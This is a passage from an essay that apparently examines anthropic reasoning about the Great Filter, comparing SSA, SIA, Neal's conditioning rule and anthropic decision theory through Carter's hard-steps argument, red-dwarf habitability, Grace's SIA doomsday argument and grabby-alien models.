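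With t at 4.5 billion years, this gives a 94 per cent probability that the expected time is between 1 and 100 billion years. SIA therefore favours the near-match with the Sun's lifetime that Carter set aside in advance as a coincidence. Expected times above 100 billion years get only about 4 per cent. Capping the prior at a trillion years hardly changes that figure, whereas under SSA the same cap lowered the probability of such long times from 84 to 37 per cent.

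Carter's two conclusions therefore depend on different assumptions. The date when we evolved practically rules out an expected time of a hundred million years under either rule. But an expected time much longer than the habitable window keeps most of its probability only under SSA with a wide prior.

SIA also implies that civilisations are common. If τ is less than ten times t, at least a fifth of suitable planets produce observers within a 10-billion-year window. Something else would then have to explain why none of those observers have visibly spread through space, which is the idea behind the SIA doomsday argument.

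### The presumptuous philosopher

The main objection to SIA comes from an example of Bostrom's. Physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories of the universe, which fit the evidence equally well. One implies that there are a trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run an experiment to find out which is right. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more probable. If the experiment then favours the theory with fewer observers by a thousand to one, the philosopher still considers the other theory a billion times more probable.

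SIA leads to similar confidence about τ, because our date then favours an expected time of 10 billion years over one of 10²⁰ years by about six billion to one. Suppose biochemists calculated that some necessary step takes 10²⁰ years on average, with only a one in a thousand chance of a mistake. Someone who accepted SIA and initially thought the two values equally probable should still bet millions to one that the biochemists were mistaken. It seems wrong that reflecting on one's own existence could outweigh such strong evidence from chemistry.

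Carlsmith agrees that this is a bad result, but thinks that SSA has worse ones. Imagine that you are the only person in existence, you are wearing a red jacket, and God is about to toss a fair coin to decide whether to create a million people in blue jackets or nobody. With everyone in the reference class, SSA implies odds of about a million to one that he will create nobody, since otherwise you would be a very unusual person. By the same reasoning, you could try to save a puppy from a rolling boulder by resolving to create a trillion people if the boulder hits it.

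Carter assumed an infinite universe, which creates a further difficulty for SIA. Infinitely many observers would share our situation whatever the value of τ, so we can't compare the values by counting observers. We could instead compare the number of observers per planet, which gives the same formula as before, but that adds a rule to SIA. Carlsmith notes that infinite universes also cause problems for SSA.

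### Who belongs in the reference class?

The reference class matters as much for Carter's argument as for the chimpanzees. If we include only observers who arrived 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, n/r is 1 for every value of τ. Our date is then no evidence about τ, and we lose even the case against a very short expected time. Carlsmith makes the same point about the jackets. If your reference class contains only people with exactly your evidence, seeing a red jacket leaves the probability of heads at 1/2, even though red jackets are ten times as common if the coin landed tails.

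A very wide class causes a different problem. Suppose that animals evolve easily and the hard step is intelligence. If the class includes animals, then planets where intelligence never evolves also contribute members to it. Animals vastly outnumber intelligent observers, so r hardly depends on τ, and n/r becomes proportional to (1/τ)e^(−t/τ). That is the SIA formula, so SSA now also favours an expected time of about 4.5 billion years. (If the hard step were the origin of life, including animals would make no difference, because the planets that failed would have none.)

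Carter therefore needs a reference class that includes observers who arrive at other dates but excludes animals. His phrase "comparable intelligent observers" describes such a class. Excluding animals is natural, because they don't wonder whether their species arrived late. But SSA doesn't require this choice of class, and the conclusion about τ depends on it.

Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, notes that there is no agreed reference class and argues that SSA without any restriction leads to solipsism. Every additional observer who differs from you makes it less likely that a random draw would pick you, so the theory that best fits your evidence is that you are the only conscious being in the world. Lacki doesn't think SIA is a good remedy, because it requires people to start out absurdly confident that the population is huge.

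### Using everything you remember

The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proposed doing without both assumptions. His rule is to take everything you know, including all your memories, and ask how probable it is under each theory that someone somewhere has exactly those memories. The rule is "non-indexical" because it leaves out the fact that this someone is you.

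Neal describes an experiment with between 1 and 20 volunteers, where every number is equally probable beforehand. You are one of them. You toss a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. If you treat your evidence as "some volunteer got heads, tails, tails", then 20 volunteers are about seven times as probable as one. But you also know your hair colour, your school and your opinion of rice pudding. The chance that any given volunteer matches all of this is tiny, so the chance that somebody does is proportional to the number of volunteers, which makes 20 volunteers twenty times as probable as one.

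Like each additional volunteer, each additional planet where observers arise around our date is another chance for someone with your memories to exist. Neal's rule therefore gives the same likelihood for τ as SIA, (1/τ)e^(−t/τ), without needing a reference class. But it requires a universe small enough that exact duplicates of you are unlikely. In Carter's infinite universe, someone with your memories exists whatever τ is.

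Neal tests this answer by imagining that we have neighbours. In 1983 L. S. Marochnik proposed that Earth-like planets can form only in a band at a certain distance from the centre of the Galaxy. Suppose that a tenth of the stars are in this band, and that the theory is initially as probable as a rival on which planets form everywhere. We then discover that the Sun is in the band. Under SSA, we should now favour Marochnik's theory by ten to one, because on the rival theory we had only a one-in-ten chance of being there.

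Suppose that, whichever theory is true, a dozen intelligent beings made of plasma live in the atmosphere of every star. When those in the Sun learn that their star has an inhabited planet, they should favour the rival theory by ten to one, since few stars have such planets on Marochnik's theory. When they also learn that the Sun is in the band, the odds return to even. They now have the same evidence as we do, but we think Marochnik's theory is ten times as probable as its rival, while they think the two are equally probable. If both groups use Neal's rule, they agree that the odds are even.

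Both groups could also agree by using SSA with a single reference class that contains them all. But then the answer depends on how many star-beings there are. The odds are ten to one if there are few of them and one to one if they greatly outnumber us. Neal thinks the number of star-beings should have no bearing on where planets form.

In Carter's problem, star-beings in the Sun would be in the same position as the alien surveyors who picked the young Earth in advance. The star-beings would have existed whether or not observers ever evolved here, so they would not divide by the chance of success. This is a good but not decisive argument against Carter's division. Someone who accepts SSA can reply that if we met star-beings, we would learn something about the population we belong to and could reasonably change our minds.

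Neal's distinction between two kinds of theory also weakens the presumptuous philosopher objection. He thinks our existence favours theories that put more observers into a universe of the same size, but he finds no clear answer for theories that make the universe larger. A shorter τ makes observers more common without making the universe larger, so on his view our existence favours it.

He also argues that what we see around us limits how common observers can be. Someone with your memories has to come from a planet that no other species colonised first, and must never have noticed any aliens. Let p be the chance that a suitable planet produces a species like ours, and let pK be the expected number of such species that would have reached or contacted us by now. If they arise independently, the chance that you exist undisturbed is proportional to:

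p × e^(−pK)

The probability that you exist is greatest when pK is 1. A higher p, meaning easier evolution, makes your existence less probable because another species would usually have got here first. If very few species ever spread or send signals, K is small and p can be large, so the result depends on how much of the filter lies in the future.

### Putting the random draw back

Neal mentions a version of his rule that also takes into account the fact that your memories are yours. He rejects it because he thinks it would require everyone to have a mystical "essence" on top of their memories. Brewer and colleagues adopt this version, full indexical conditioning, because they think Neal's own rule leads to the presumptuous philosopher's mistake. Their version includes a factor of 1/M for being one observer among M, which is SSA's random draw. They justify this factor without essences by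 imagining a professor who is writing a program that will draw conclusions from its user's memories. If the universe contains M observers, the professor cannot predict which of them will use the program.

They applied the rule to the early start of life on Earth. Let τ now be the expected time for life to begin, t_L the time it actually took, t the present age of the Earth, and N the number of habitable planets. The likelihood is proportional to the product of three factors:

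- 1 − e^(−NT/τ), the chance that life begins anywhere
- (1 − e^(−t/τ)) / (1 − e^(−T/τ)), the chance that life has begun by now, if it begins within the window at all
- (1/τ)e^(−t_L/τ) / (1 − e^(−t/τ)), the density for its beginning at t_L, if it has begun by now

Brewer's 2008 formula is the last factor alone, and a simplified version of Kipping's formula multiplies the last factor by the middle one. Brewer and colleagues put t_L at half a billion years. With t at 4.5 billion years and T at 10 billion, the last factor favours an expected time τ of half a billion years over an extremely long one by about 3.3 to one. The middle factor favours it by 2.2 to one, so the combined odds are about seven to one. With a million habitable planets, the factor for life beginning anywhere matters only when τ approaches 10¹⁶ years.

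Under Neal's rule, the odds against an expected time τ would keep growing with τ, and would already be more than 700 to one at a trillion years. Brewer and colleagues' result therefore leaves much more room for the possibility that life hardly ever begins. However, they assume that every planet with life has the same number of observers, no matter when its life began, and they accept that this may be unrealistic.

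Brewer and colleagues also conclude that the choice of reference class makes no real difference, provided the class is wide enough for the question. In their example, Alice was born in Wales and has no idea how many people live there or in the United States. If she starts by treating every possible Welsh share of the combined population as equally probable, her birthplace raises the probability that Wales is the larger country from 1/2 to 3/4. If she widens the class to the United Kingdom and North America, the likelihood of her being born in Wales becomes the British share of all these people multiplied by the Welsh share of the British. They conclude that her birthplace is evidence about each of these shares.

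This works when the additional share is a separate unknown. When we add animals to Carter's reference class, the additional share is the proportion of intelligent observers in the class. That proportion depends on τ, which we are trying to estimate, so widening the class changes the answer. Brewer and colleagues seem too optimistic in suggesting that conclusions about how rarely intelligence evolves will probably hold however broadly we define intelligence.

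### Why are we early, and why is our star yellow?

If we are a random sample of all observers, our place in the universe should be fairly typical. Kipping (2025), in *Solar Hegemony*, describes two ways it is atypical. Stars will shine for about 10 trillion years, and we live in roughly the first 0.1 per cent of that time. More than three quarters of all stars are red dwarfs, which are smaller and cooler than the Sun, but we don't live around one. Red dwarfs also last much longer than the Sun. *Formulation & Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox* (2021) gives a lifetime of about 100 billion years for one with half the Sun's mass, and about 10 trillion years for the smallest.

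Hard steps make our position even stranger, because the chance of completing n of them grows as Tⁿ, where T is the time available. Suppose planets stay habitable for as long as their stars shine. A planet orbiting a red dwarf with half the Sun's mass then has ten times as long as a planet orbiting a star like the Sun. With three hard steps, it is a thousand (10³) times as likely to produce observers. For the smallest red dwarfs, which last a thousand times as long as the Sun, the factor is a billion. Most observers should therefore live around red dwarfs in the distant future.

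Carter's sampling assumption counts against his own conclusion if some planets have much longer windows than ours. Suppose there is only one step, and that half of all suitable planets have windows of 10 billion years and half have windows of 10 trillion. If τ is 10 billion years, about 39 per cent of the planets that ever produce observers have the shorter window. If τ is extremely long, only one in a thousand does. Under SSA, our date and star would favour a τ of 10 billion years over an extremely long one by about 390 to one. The likelihood was flat before only because we had counted no planets with longer windows than ours. To keep it flat, Carter needs a reason why observers don't arise in large numbers around red stars later on.

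Hanson and colleagues calculated how early we arrived compared with all advanced life, past and future. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, we are among the earliest 1 per cent under nearly all the assumptions they tried. With six hard steps, we are among the earliest 11 per cent even if no planet stays habitable for longer than 10 billion years.

Being in an improbable position is evidence only if some other theory makes that position more probable. In a parable by Lacki, a teacher notes that about 109 billion humans have been born. The teacher reasons that we are unlikely to be at the exact centre of history, and concludes with 95 per cent confidence that the number still to be born is not between 98 and 119 billion. The conclusion follows, but we could reason the same way about any other point in history.

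Hanson and colleagues offer such a theory, in which expanding civilisations set a deadline. The chance that one has appeared in a given region by time t rises as tⁿ, and their middle estimate for n is six. No newcomer can arise in territory that an expanding civilisation holds and still see an empty universe. Everyone who sees an empty universe must therefore have arisen before expanding civilisations filled it, however many trillions of years red dwarfs last. Hanson and colleagues assume that our date is a typical one for starting such an expansion, and predict that we could meet another civilisation in 200 million to 2 billion years.

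This explanation works for any form of life around any kind of star. The usual alternative is that red dwarfs' planets are uninhabitable, perhaps because of stellar flares or because one side of the planet always faces the star. Hanson and colleagues object that this assumes advanced life has to develop much as it did on Earth. They point out that many planets seem to be covered in water, and that most of these problems would matter little there. But their own theory assumes the same kind of random sampling as Carter's, so it can't be used to justify the sampling assumption.

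The deadline also helps explain why we exist now. If it falls at about the present, no planet has had much more than 13 billion years, so the factor of a billion disappears. It explains less well why we orbit a star like the Sun, because red dwarfs still outnumber such stars.

Kipping tested explanations of both facts together by simulating the births and deaths of a million stars. The most successful explanations included a minimum mass, below which stars never have observers. A minimum mass alone made our position about 1,600 times as likely as luck did. It also did 33 times as well as a fixed limit on how long planets remain suitable, whatever their star, and, by Kipping's figures, about 70 times as well as a universal cut-off date. The last comparison is a little unfair to Hanson and colleagues, because Kipping's cut-off could be hundreds of billions of years away, while theirs is close.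 If planets remain suitable for 10 billion years, Kipping found with 95 per cent confidence that stars below about a third of the Sun's mass, which make up some two thirds of all stars, have no observers.

The simulation included no hard steps, which would have made luck an even less plausible explanation. Other estimates make our position much less unusual. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Wolf (2017), in *Why do we find ourselves around a yellow star*, found that it might be only a slight anomaly, of a kind that chance regularly produces, though Kipping says their method had a normalisation problem.

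Brewer and colleagues also draw a more cautious conclusion. Let Y and R be the numbers of observers who ever live around yellow and red stars, and let f(t) be the share of the yellow-star observers, per billion years, who live at cosmic time t. The likelihood of our star and date together is proportional to:

Y × f(13.8 billion years) / (Y + R)

Y and R count individuals, so yellow stars may support larger populations rather than more civilisations. The formula also does not include when the red-star observers live. Our position around a yellow star is evidence against red stars having the vast majority of observers, but it is compatible with equal numbers, and most of the red-star observers could still be in the distant future. The time at which we live would be evidence against that only if we had reason to think that life follows a similar timetable around both kinds of star.

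Under SIA or Neal's rule, the fact that we orbit a yellow star is no evidence about whether red stars have observers. Observers around red stars are not in our situation, so whether they exist doesn't change the probability that we do. Kipping accepts that someone could start with a strong preference for a universe with more observers, and that this could outweigh the factor of 1,600, but objects that such a preference is practically immune to data. But SIA hardly seems presumptuous here, because it only leaves the probability that red stars have observers where it was before we considered our own position.

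Astronomers can use telescopes to test whether red dwarfs' planets are habitable, without choosing a sampling rule. Kipping cites Webb telescope observations of three planets around the red dwarf TRAPPIST-1, which are consistent with bare rock with no atmosphere, although the data are still inconclusive for the farthest of the three from the star.

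## Does our existence suggest that the filter is ahead?

If civilisations like ours are common, as SIA implies, something must stop nearly all of them from expanding, because the sky looks empty. Katja Grace published this argument in 2010 in *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead*, concluding that the filter lies ahead of us. The conclusion depends on SIA, or on a reference class with a similar effect, and on not counting simulated people.

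### Two worlds with the same filter

Suppose the universe has a million planets, and two possible worlds are equally likely. In the first, only one planet reaches our stage, and its civilisation goes on to expand. In the second, every planet reaches our stage, but only one civilisation expands. The total filter is one in a million in both worlds, but it lies entirely before our stage in the first and entirely after it in the second.

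Under SIA, we weight each world by the number of civilisations in our situation. That number is one in the first world and a million in the second, so the odds are a million to one that the filter is ahead. This weighting lowers our chance of expanding from about 50 per cent to about two in a million.

Grace's own example has three planets and three stages, with us at the middle stage. One planet reaches the last stage in every case, but the filter can be in any of three places:

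| Position of the filter | Planets reaching stage 1 | Stage 2 (ours) | Stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before stage 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Between stages 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Between stages 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

SIA first weights the three worlds by their total populations, 3:5:7. Given that we are at the middle stage, the odds become 1:1:3. Grace notes that with a realistic number of planets, the last number in these odds would be enormous.

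Brian Tomasik raised an objection in *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* and later withdrew it. You know so much about the Earth that nobody on another planet within any reasonable distance could have exactly your experiences. So only one civilisation can contain you, however many reach our stage. Tomasik inferred that the other 999,999 civilisations in the second world should make no difference.

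Your existence on Earth is evidence for whichever kind of filter makes it more probable. The mistake was to compare "the filter is early and you exist on Earth" with "the filter is late and you exist on Earth", because both hypotheses include your existence, so it can't favour either. Tomasik gives an example with four planets, where you are certain to exist if the Earth has life. If the filter is early and only one planet has life, the chance that the Earth has life is 1/4. If the filter is late and all four planets have life, the chance is 1, so your existence favours the late filter by four to one.

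Whitmire used the same kind of likelihood for the origin of life, and anyone who rejected his use of it has the same reason to reject it here.

### What if we are a random draw?

Under SSA, the answer depends on the reference class. We compare the share of the class that is in our situation in each world, counting the population of one civilisation at our stage as one unit. The second row of the table includes the expanded civilisation, whose population is a billion times ours. The third row includes animals instead, and we assume that every planet in both worlds has one unit of them.

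| Reference class | Share in our situation, first world | Second world | Odds that the filter is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations at our stage | 1 | 1 | even |
| Those and the expanded civilisation | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,001 | about a million to one |
| Those at our stage and animals | 1 in 1,000,001 | 1 in 2 | about 500,000 to one |

In the second row, nearly everyone in the first world belongs to the expanded civilisation, so you would be extremely unlikely to find yourself at our stage. In the second world, the other 999,999 civilisations make this a thousand-to-one chance. In the third row, the first world is full of planets where life never got beyond animals, which again makes our situation unusual.

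In an undergraduate thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), Grace compared SIA, SSA and Neal's rule and concluded that all three make human extinction more likely than we would otherwise think, although SSA gives different results with some parameters. In a summary, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace explains that SSA favours larger filters between us and any later stage in the reference class, and smaller ones between us and any earlier stage in it. SSA implies little about steps outside the class. Grace argues that we therefore need not settle which rule is right before becoming more pessimistic.

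The first row of the table is an exception that matters for Carter's argument. His sampling assumption gives no reason to expect a future filter if his "comparable intelligent observers" belong only to civilisations like ours, but a very strong reason if they also include the far more numerous descendants of such civilisations. His conclusion about our evolution is the same either way, provided every civilisation has equally many descendants, so people may well adopt his argument without noticing that the choice matters.

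### A different doomsday argument

Robin Hanson had adopted SIA years before Grace's result because it blocks the ordinary doomsday argument. In *Beware future filters*, he wrote that after learning SIA leads to a different argument for doom, he had drastically raised his estimate of the risk to humanity and become "far more eager to improve our refuges".

The ordinary doomsday argument uses SSA with all humans in the reference class. About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the final total is equally likely to be 200 billion or 200 trillion. The chance that a random human has your place in the order of births is one in 200 billion in the first case and one in 200 trillion in the second, so your place favours the smaller total by a thousand to one. SIA multiplies the probability of each case by its total population, which favours the larger total by the same factor, so the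 two effects cancel.

In *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, Grace explains why SSA and SIA don't cancel for the filter. The ordinary doomsday argument compares futures that differ only in how many people are *unlike* you, because exactly one person has your birth rank in either. The filter's location also affects how many people are *like* you, and both SSA and SIA favour having more of them. In the two-world example, including the expanded civilisation, the total populations are about 1 billion and 1.001 billion units. Multiplying by them hardly changes the million-to-one odds, and slightly strengthens the case for a future filter.

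### Adding time and space

Stuart Armstrong first accepted Grace's argument, then objected in *SIA won't doom you* that it does not work as presented. Every argument about the filter depends on time, and we know roughly how old the Galaxy and the universe are. If many civilisations had reached our stage long ago, some might have expanded and prevented us from evolving. We should therefore count only the civilisations that reach our stage at about our date, in a region that nobody else has taken.

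Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, made a count of this kind. They assume that civilisations at our stage appear at random places, at an overall rate γ, and that a fraction q of them go on to expand. Those that do spread in all directions at a constant speed v, a fraction of the speed of light, and occupy every galaxy they reach. The number of civilisations that appear today in unoccupied space is then proportional to:

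γ × e^(−γqv³s)

Here s is a fixed number that depends on the history of planet formation and the expansion of the universe. The first factor grows as civilisations become more common. The second is the share of space that is still free, which shrinks as civilisations become more common, become more likely to expand, or expand faster. Neal's formula for the chance of existing undisturbed has the same form.

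Nobody knows γ to within dozens of factors of ten, so Olson and Ord give it a log-uniform prior, whose density is proportional to 1/γ. This cancels the γ in front. Adding up the remaining exponential over all values of γ gives 1/(qv³s), so SIA changes any prior beliefs about q and v as follows:

P(q) → P(q)/q and P(v) → P(v)/v³

Both results need rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The first holds because, if civilisations are a tenth as likely to expand, there can be ten times as many of them for the same amount of free space.

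Suppose you think that q is either 50 per cent or 1 per cent, with equal probability. Your estimate of humanity's chance of expanding is then about 26 per cent. After the change, the lower value has a 98 per cent probability, and your estimate falls to 2 per cent. How far the estimate can fall depends on the lowest value of q you consider possible. With a uniform prior that starts at one in 10,000, the probability that q is below 1 per cent rises from 1 to 50 per cent. If the prior starts at one in 100 million, that probability rises to 75 per cent.

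This answers Armstrong's objection, at least in this model. Our date enters the calculation through s, but s cancels when we rescale, so the result would be the same at another date. The result also requires only that nobody has taken over our own part of the universe, not that the sky is empty, so the poor coverage of searches for aliens does not weaken it.

### Does failing to expand mean dying out?

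A civilisation might fail to expand because it died out or because it preferred to stay at home. Olson and Ord show that the extra pessimism must apply to both possibilities. If q is the product of two independent chances, of surviving and of expanding after surviving, the same adjustment applies to each as to q. This holds for any number of independent obstacles that every civilisation must face.

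The change can be much larger for some obstacles than for others. If you are sure that the chance of surviving is either 90 or 50 per cent, and consider the two equally likely, SIA raises the probability of the lower figure only to 64 per cent. If you have no idea whether interstellar settlement ever appeals to anyone, your estimate of the chance that it does can fall much further. SIA therefore makes extinction more likely, by an amount that depends on how confident you already were that we would survive.

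The more confident we are that the filter is ahead, the less we should expect some disasters, too. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* considers one of these, an "unfriendly AI" that destroys its makers and then spreads through space. This would not explain an empty sky, because we would see such AI systems expanding or they would already have wiped us out. In Olson and Ord's model, a civilisation that ended this way would count as one that expanded.

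### Can spacecraft test SIA?

Olson and Ord propose testing their reasoning by its other prediction, which concerns the speed of expansion. If a top practical speed of a tenth of the speed of light otherwise seemed as likely as one of nine tenths, SIA would favour the slower speed by 729 to one, by the rule P(v)/v³. We should therefore doubt SIA, and with it the pessimism about our survival, if engineers later find that very fast travel is practical. Olson and Ord suggest watching projects such as Breakthrough Starshot, which aims to send tiny probes at a fifth of the speed of light.

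This test has a weakness, which their own formulas reveal. A search that finds no expanding civilisations pushes estimates of v back up, because SIA had favoured low speeds along with large numbers of civilisations that we ought to be able to see. If the search would have detected a share f of the visible ones, P(v) is divided by v³ + f(1 − v³) instead of v³. For the two lectures, this gives:

| Share of visible expansions that a search would detect (f) | Odds for the slower speed after finding none |
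|---|---|
| None | 729 to one |
| 1% | 67 to one |
| 10% | 7.5 to one |
| 50% | 1.7 to one |
| All | even |

Fast spacecraft would be strong evidence against SIA only if existing searches would have missed nearly every expanding civilisation. Olson and Ord leave open what f is for current astronomy. Someone who infers the Great Filter from the empty sky presumably thinks f is fairly high, and so should expect to learn little from the test.

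The search has no effect on q. Only our own expansion would affect it, and that would exactly cancel the factor of 1/q. Olson and Ord point out that we would learn this good news too late for it to guide us.

### Cook's model

Olson and Ord treat the difficulty of evolving a civilisation as a single unknown rate. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022), by Tristan Cook, divides that difficulty into steps. The model has eight unknowns, including the number of hard steps, their average difficulty, the length of any delays, the chance of passing all the one-chance steps, and the share of civilisations that expand. Cook's main prior resembles the one Sandberg and colleagues used for the Drake equation. Cook updates this prior on the evidence that we arrived 4.5 billion years into a habitable window of about 5.5 billion and see no expanding civilisations.

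Under SIA, many civilisations will almost certainly expand into the part of the universe we could reach, while under SSA there is about an 85 per cent chance that none will. The SSA result contradicts Hanson and colleagues, who expected such civilisations while implicitly using SSA. Cook warns that this result depends heavily on whether planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life.

Cook also searched a million randomly generated worlds for the one that made our observations most likely. That world has five hard steps, averaging 75 billion years each, and 1.5 billion years of delays. About 7,000 expanding civilisations appear in each region the size of the observable universe, and they already hold 22 per cent of space. Only 2.5 per cent of civilisations at our stage ever expand, which Cook describes as "the SIA Doomsday argument in action".

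However, most of the filter in that world is behind us. If 7,000 civilisations are 2.5 per cent of the total, then 280,000 reach our stage. Cook cites an estimate of 10¹⁹ rocky planets around stars roughly like the Sun, so about one planet in 36 trillion produces a civilisation at our stage, and one in 40 of those civilisations goes further. Our prospects would be bleak even though the past filter was nearly a trillion times larger than the future one.

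The figure of 2.5 per cent also depends a good deal on the prior. Cook assumed that at least 1 per cent of civilisations expand, which limits any future filter in the model to a factor of 100. In the model, SIA pushes the chance of expansion towards the low end of whatever range we allow, as Olson and Ord found, but the model can't determine how low that range should go.

### Simulated observers

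Under SIA, we count everyone whose evidence matches ours, and some of them may be simulated. An expanded civilisation could have enough computing power to simulate vast numbers of people who believe they are living in the 21st century. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, which Mark Xu wrote from interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, argues that counting these people reverses Grace's conclusion.

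In the two-world example, let S be the number of simulated people like us that the expanding civilisation creates, in units of the population of one civilisation at our stage. SIA then gives the following odds that the filter is ahead:

(1,000,000 + S) / (1 + S)

Without simulations, the odds are a million to one. If S is a million, they are only two to one, and if S is a trillion, they are almost even. A world where nobody expanded would have no simulated people, so SIA would count heavily against it.

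SIA favours large populations so strongly that even a small chance that such simulations are possible and that simulated people would be conscious can determine the conclusion. In Xu's example, a civilisation spread between galaxies creates a trillion times as many observers like us per galaxy as Grace's scenario would contain. SIA then favours expansion with simulations by a trillion to one, other things being equal. The conclusion is that we are probably in a simulation, and that SIA does not strongly support any view about future filters in the world outside it.

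This is a serious problem for the argument as Grace stated it, but SIA would still leave us pessimistic about our own future, whether or not we are simulated. If we assume that we are not, the simulated people drop out of the count, and the odds go back to a million to one. If we are, a detailed simulation of a civilisation spreading through space would presumably take far more computing power than a simulation of one that had never left its planet, so most simulated people would be in a history that ends before any expansion.

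### How much could evidence about the past help?

Evidence that our evolution was improbable limits the size of the future filter. Xu's post describes a simplified model in which p(past), the probability that a planet reaches our stage, multiplied by p(future), the probability that a civilisation at our stage expands, is 10⁻¹⁰. The prior on p(past) is log-uniform from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1. SIA weights each possible value of p(past) in proportion to that value, which gives a 90 per cent probability that more than a tenth of planets reach our stage, and hence that fewer than one civilisation in a billion expands.

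Now suppose biologists prove that p(past) is at most 10⁻⁸. The chance of expanding must then be at least 1 per cent. SIA still favours the highest remaining value of p(past), so the chance of expanding is probably between 1 and 10 per cent, but this is far better than one in a billion.

However, the evidence has to be almost perfect. If there were a 1 per cent chance that the biologists had made a mistake, and the original range applied in that case, the odds under SIA would be about 200,000 to one that they had. The date of our arrival can't provide evidence this strong, so someone who fully accepts SIA will seldom find evidence for a past filter convincing. The presumptuous philosopher reasons in the same way, and this is perhaps the best reason to reject SIA.

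If SIA is wrong, much of the case for pessimism fails. Suppose you give SIA a 10 per cent chance of being the right rule, and would otherwise use SSA with only civilisations at our stage in the reference class. If you average the two answers for the original example, weighted by your confidence in each rule, the probability that the filter is ahead is 55 per cent, far from a million to one. It is not obvious that we should average rules of reasoning like this, but the calculation shows how much Grace's result depends on confidence in SIA.

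### Acting without choosing a rule

Armstrong later developed anthropic decision theory, which doesn't require us to assign a probability to our being any particular observer. We keep our ordinary probabilities for the different worlds and ask what would happen if everyone who reasons as we do made the same choice. Lukas Finnveden applied this kind of reasoning in his 2019 paper *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*.

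Finnveden's introductory example compares three possibilities, in which a civilisation appears once per 10¹⁰, 10²⁰ or 10³⁰ stars. Under the first, the 10²² stars of the observable universe would have produced a trillion civilisations, and it is hard to believe that none would have reached us. Under the second, they would have produced about 100, which is easier to reconcile with what we see. In a large enough universe, there would also be 10¹⁰ times as many copies of our civilisation under the second possibility as under the third, so any choice we make would have 10¹⁰ times the effect. Someone who wants to maximise total welfare should therefore act as if civilisations are common, just as they would under SIA.

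In Finnveden's full model, other civilisations would, on average, already hold 95 per cent of the reachable universe by the time ours could get there. They would eventually take about 70 per cent of the rest, so only about 1.5 per cent would stay empty if we never expanded. This is some reason to put more effort into improving the long-term future than into preventing extinction if we expect the others to use that space well, and some reason to do the reverse if we expect them to use it badly.

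But acting as if civilisations are common is different from acting as if the filter is ahead. In the two-world example, the right policy depends on what the choice affects:

- **Life at our stage.** If we can improve life for people today, a million civilisations do so in the second world and one does in the first. We should act as if the filter is ahead, by a million to one.
- **Life after expansion.** If we can only influence how well an eventual expansion goes, exactly one civilisation benefits in each world, so we should act as if the odds are even.

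In the version of Cook's model that best fits our observations, only 2.5 per cent of civilisations expand. Cook presents a different world, where about 90 per cent expand, as the one most worth acting on for someone who cares about total welfare and can influence how an expanding civilisation uses its resources. Someone who cares about average welfare should instead act as if nobody else will expand into our part of the universe.

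Anthropic decision theory can also differ from SIA about how common life is. A comment on Finnveden's post compares a theory on which only Earth has life, and was certain to have it, with one on which every planet has a 50 per cent chance of having life. SIA favours the first by two to one because it makes our existence more likely. If we care about everyone who reasons similarly, the second matters far more, since many more of them would exist if it were true.

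### Would a safeguard work?

Suppose we find a precaution that should give any civilisation at our stage an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of expanding. If all the civilisations in the second world adopt it, we should expect about a thousand more expansions, which seems an excellent reason to adopt it ourselves. But if many of those civilisations came before us and took the same precaution, some of them should have expanded already, and we see no sign that anyone has.

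In *Future filter fatalism*, Shulman (2012) compares this to an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death tells the man that he will come for him tomorrow, so the man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. The man's choice of Aleppo was evidence that Aleppo was the wrong place to go. Similarly, if the filter is ahead and we adopt a safeguard, our choice is evidence that the safeguard fails, because others like us have probably adopted it too. For instance, if 500,000 earlier civilisations used it and none expanded, we can be 95 per cent confident that it succeeds less than six times in a million.

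We could expect a safeguard to work only if we were very confident that hardly any other civilisation had tried it or anything as good. Knowing about the Great Filter isn't enough to make us unusual, since other civilisations could easily have inferred it from seeing no sign of anyone else.

*"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox* considers responding with a strategy chosen at random, so that different civilisations try different things. If a hundred have already failed, we might make seven random yes-or-no choices, which allow 128 possible strategies. Even then, our chance of surviving would be about 1 per cent at best, because a method that usually worked would have left us with visible neighbours. Choosing at random could also be a terrible mistake if the filter is behind us, because we would be giving up ordinary precautions that nobody had tested and found useless.
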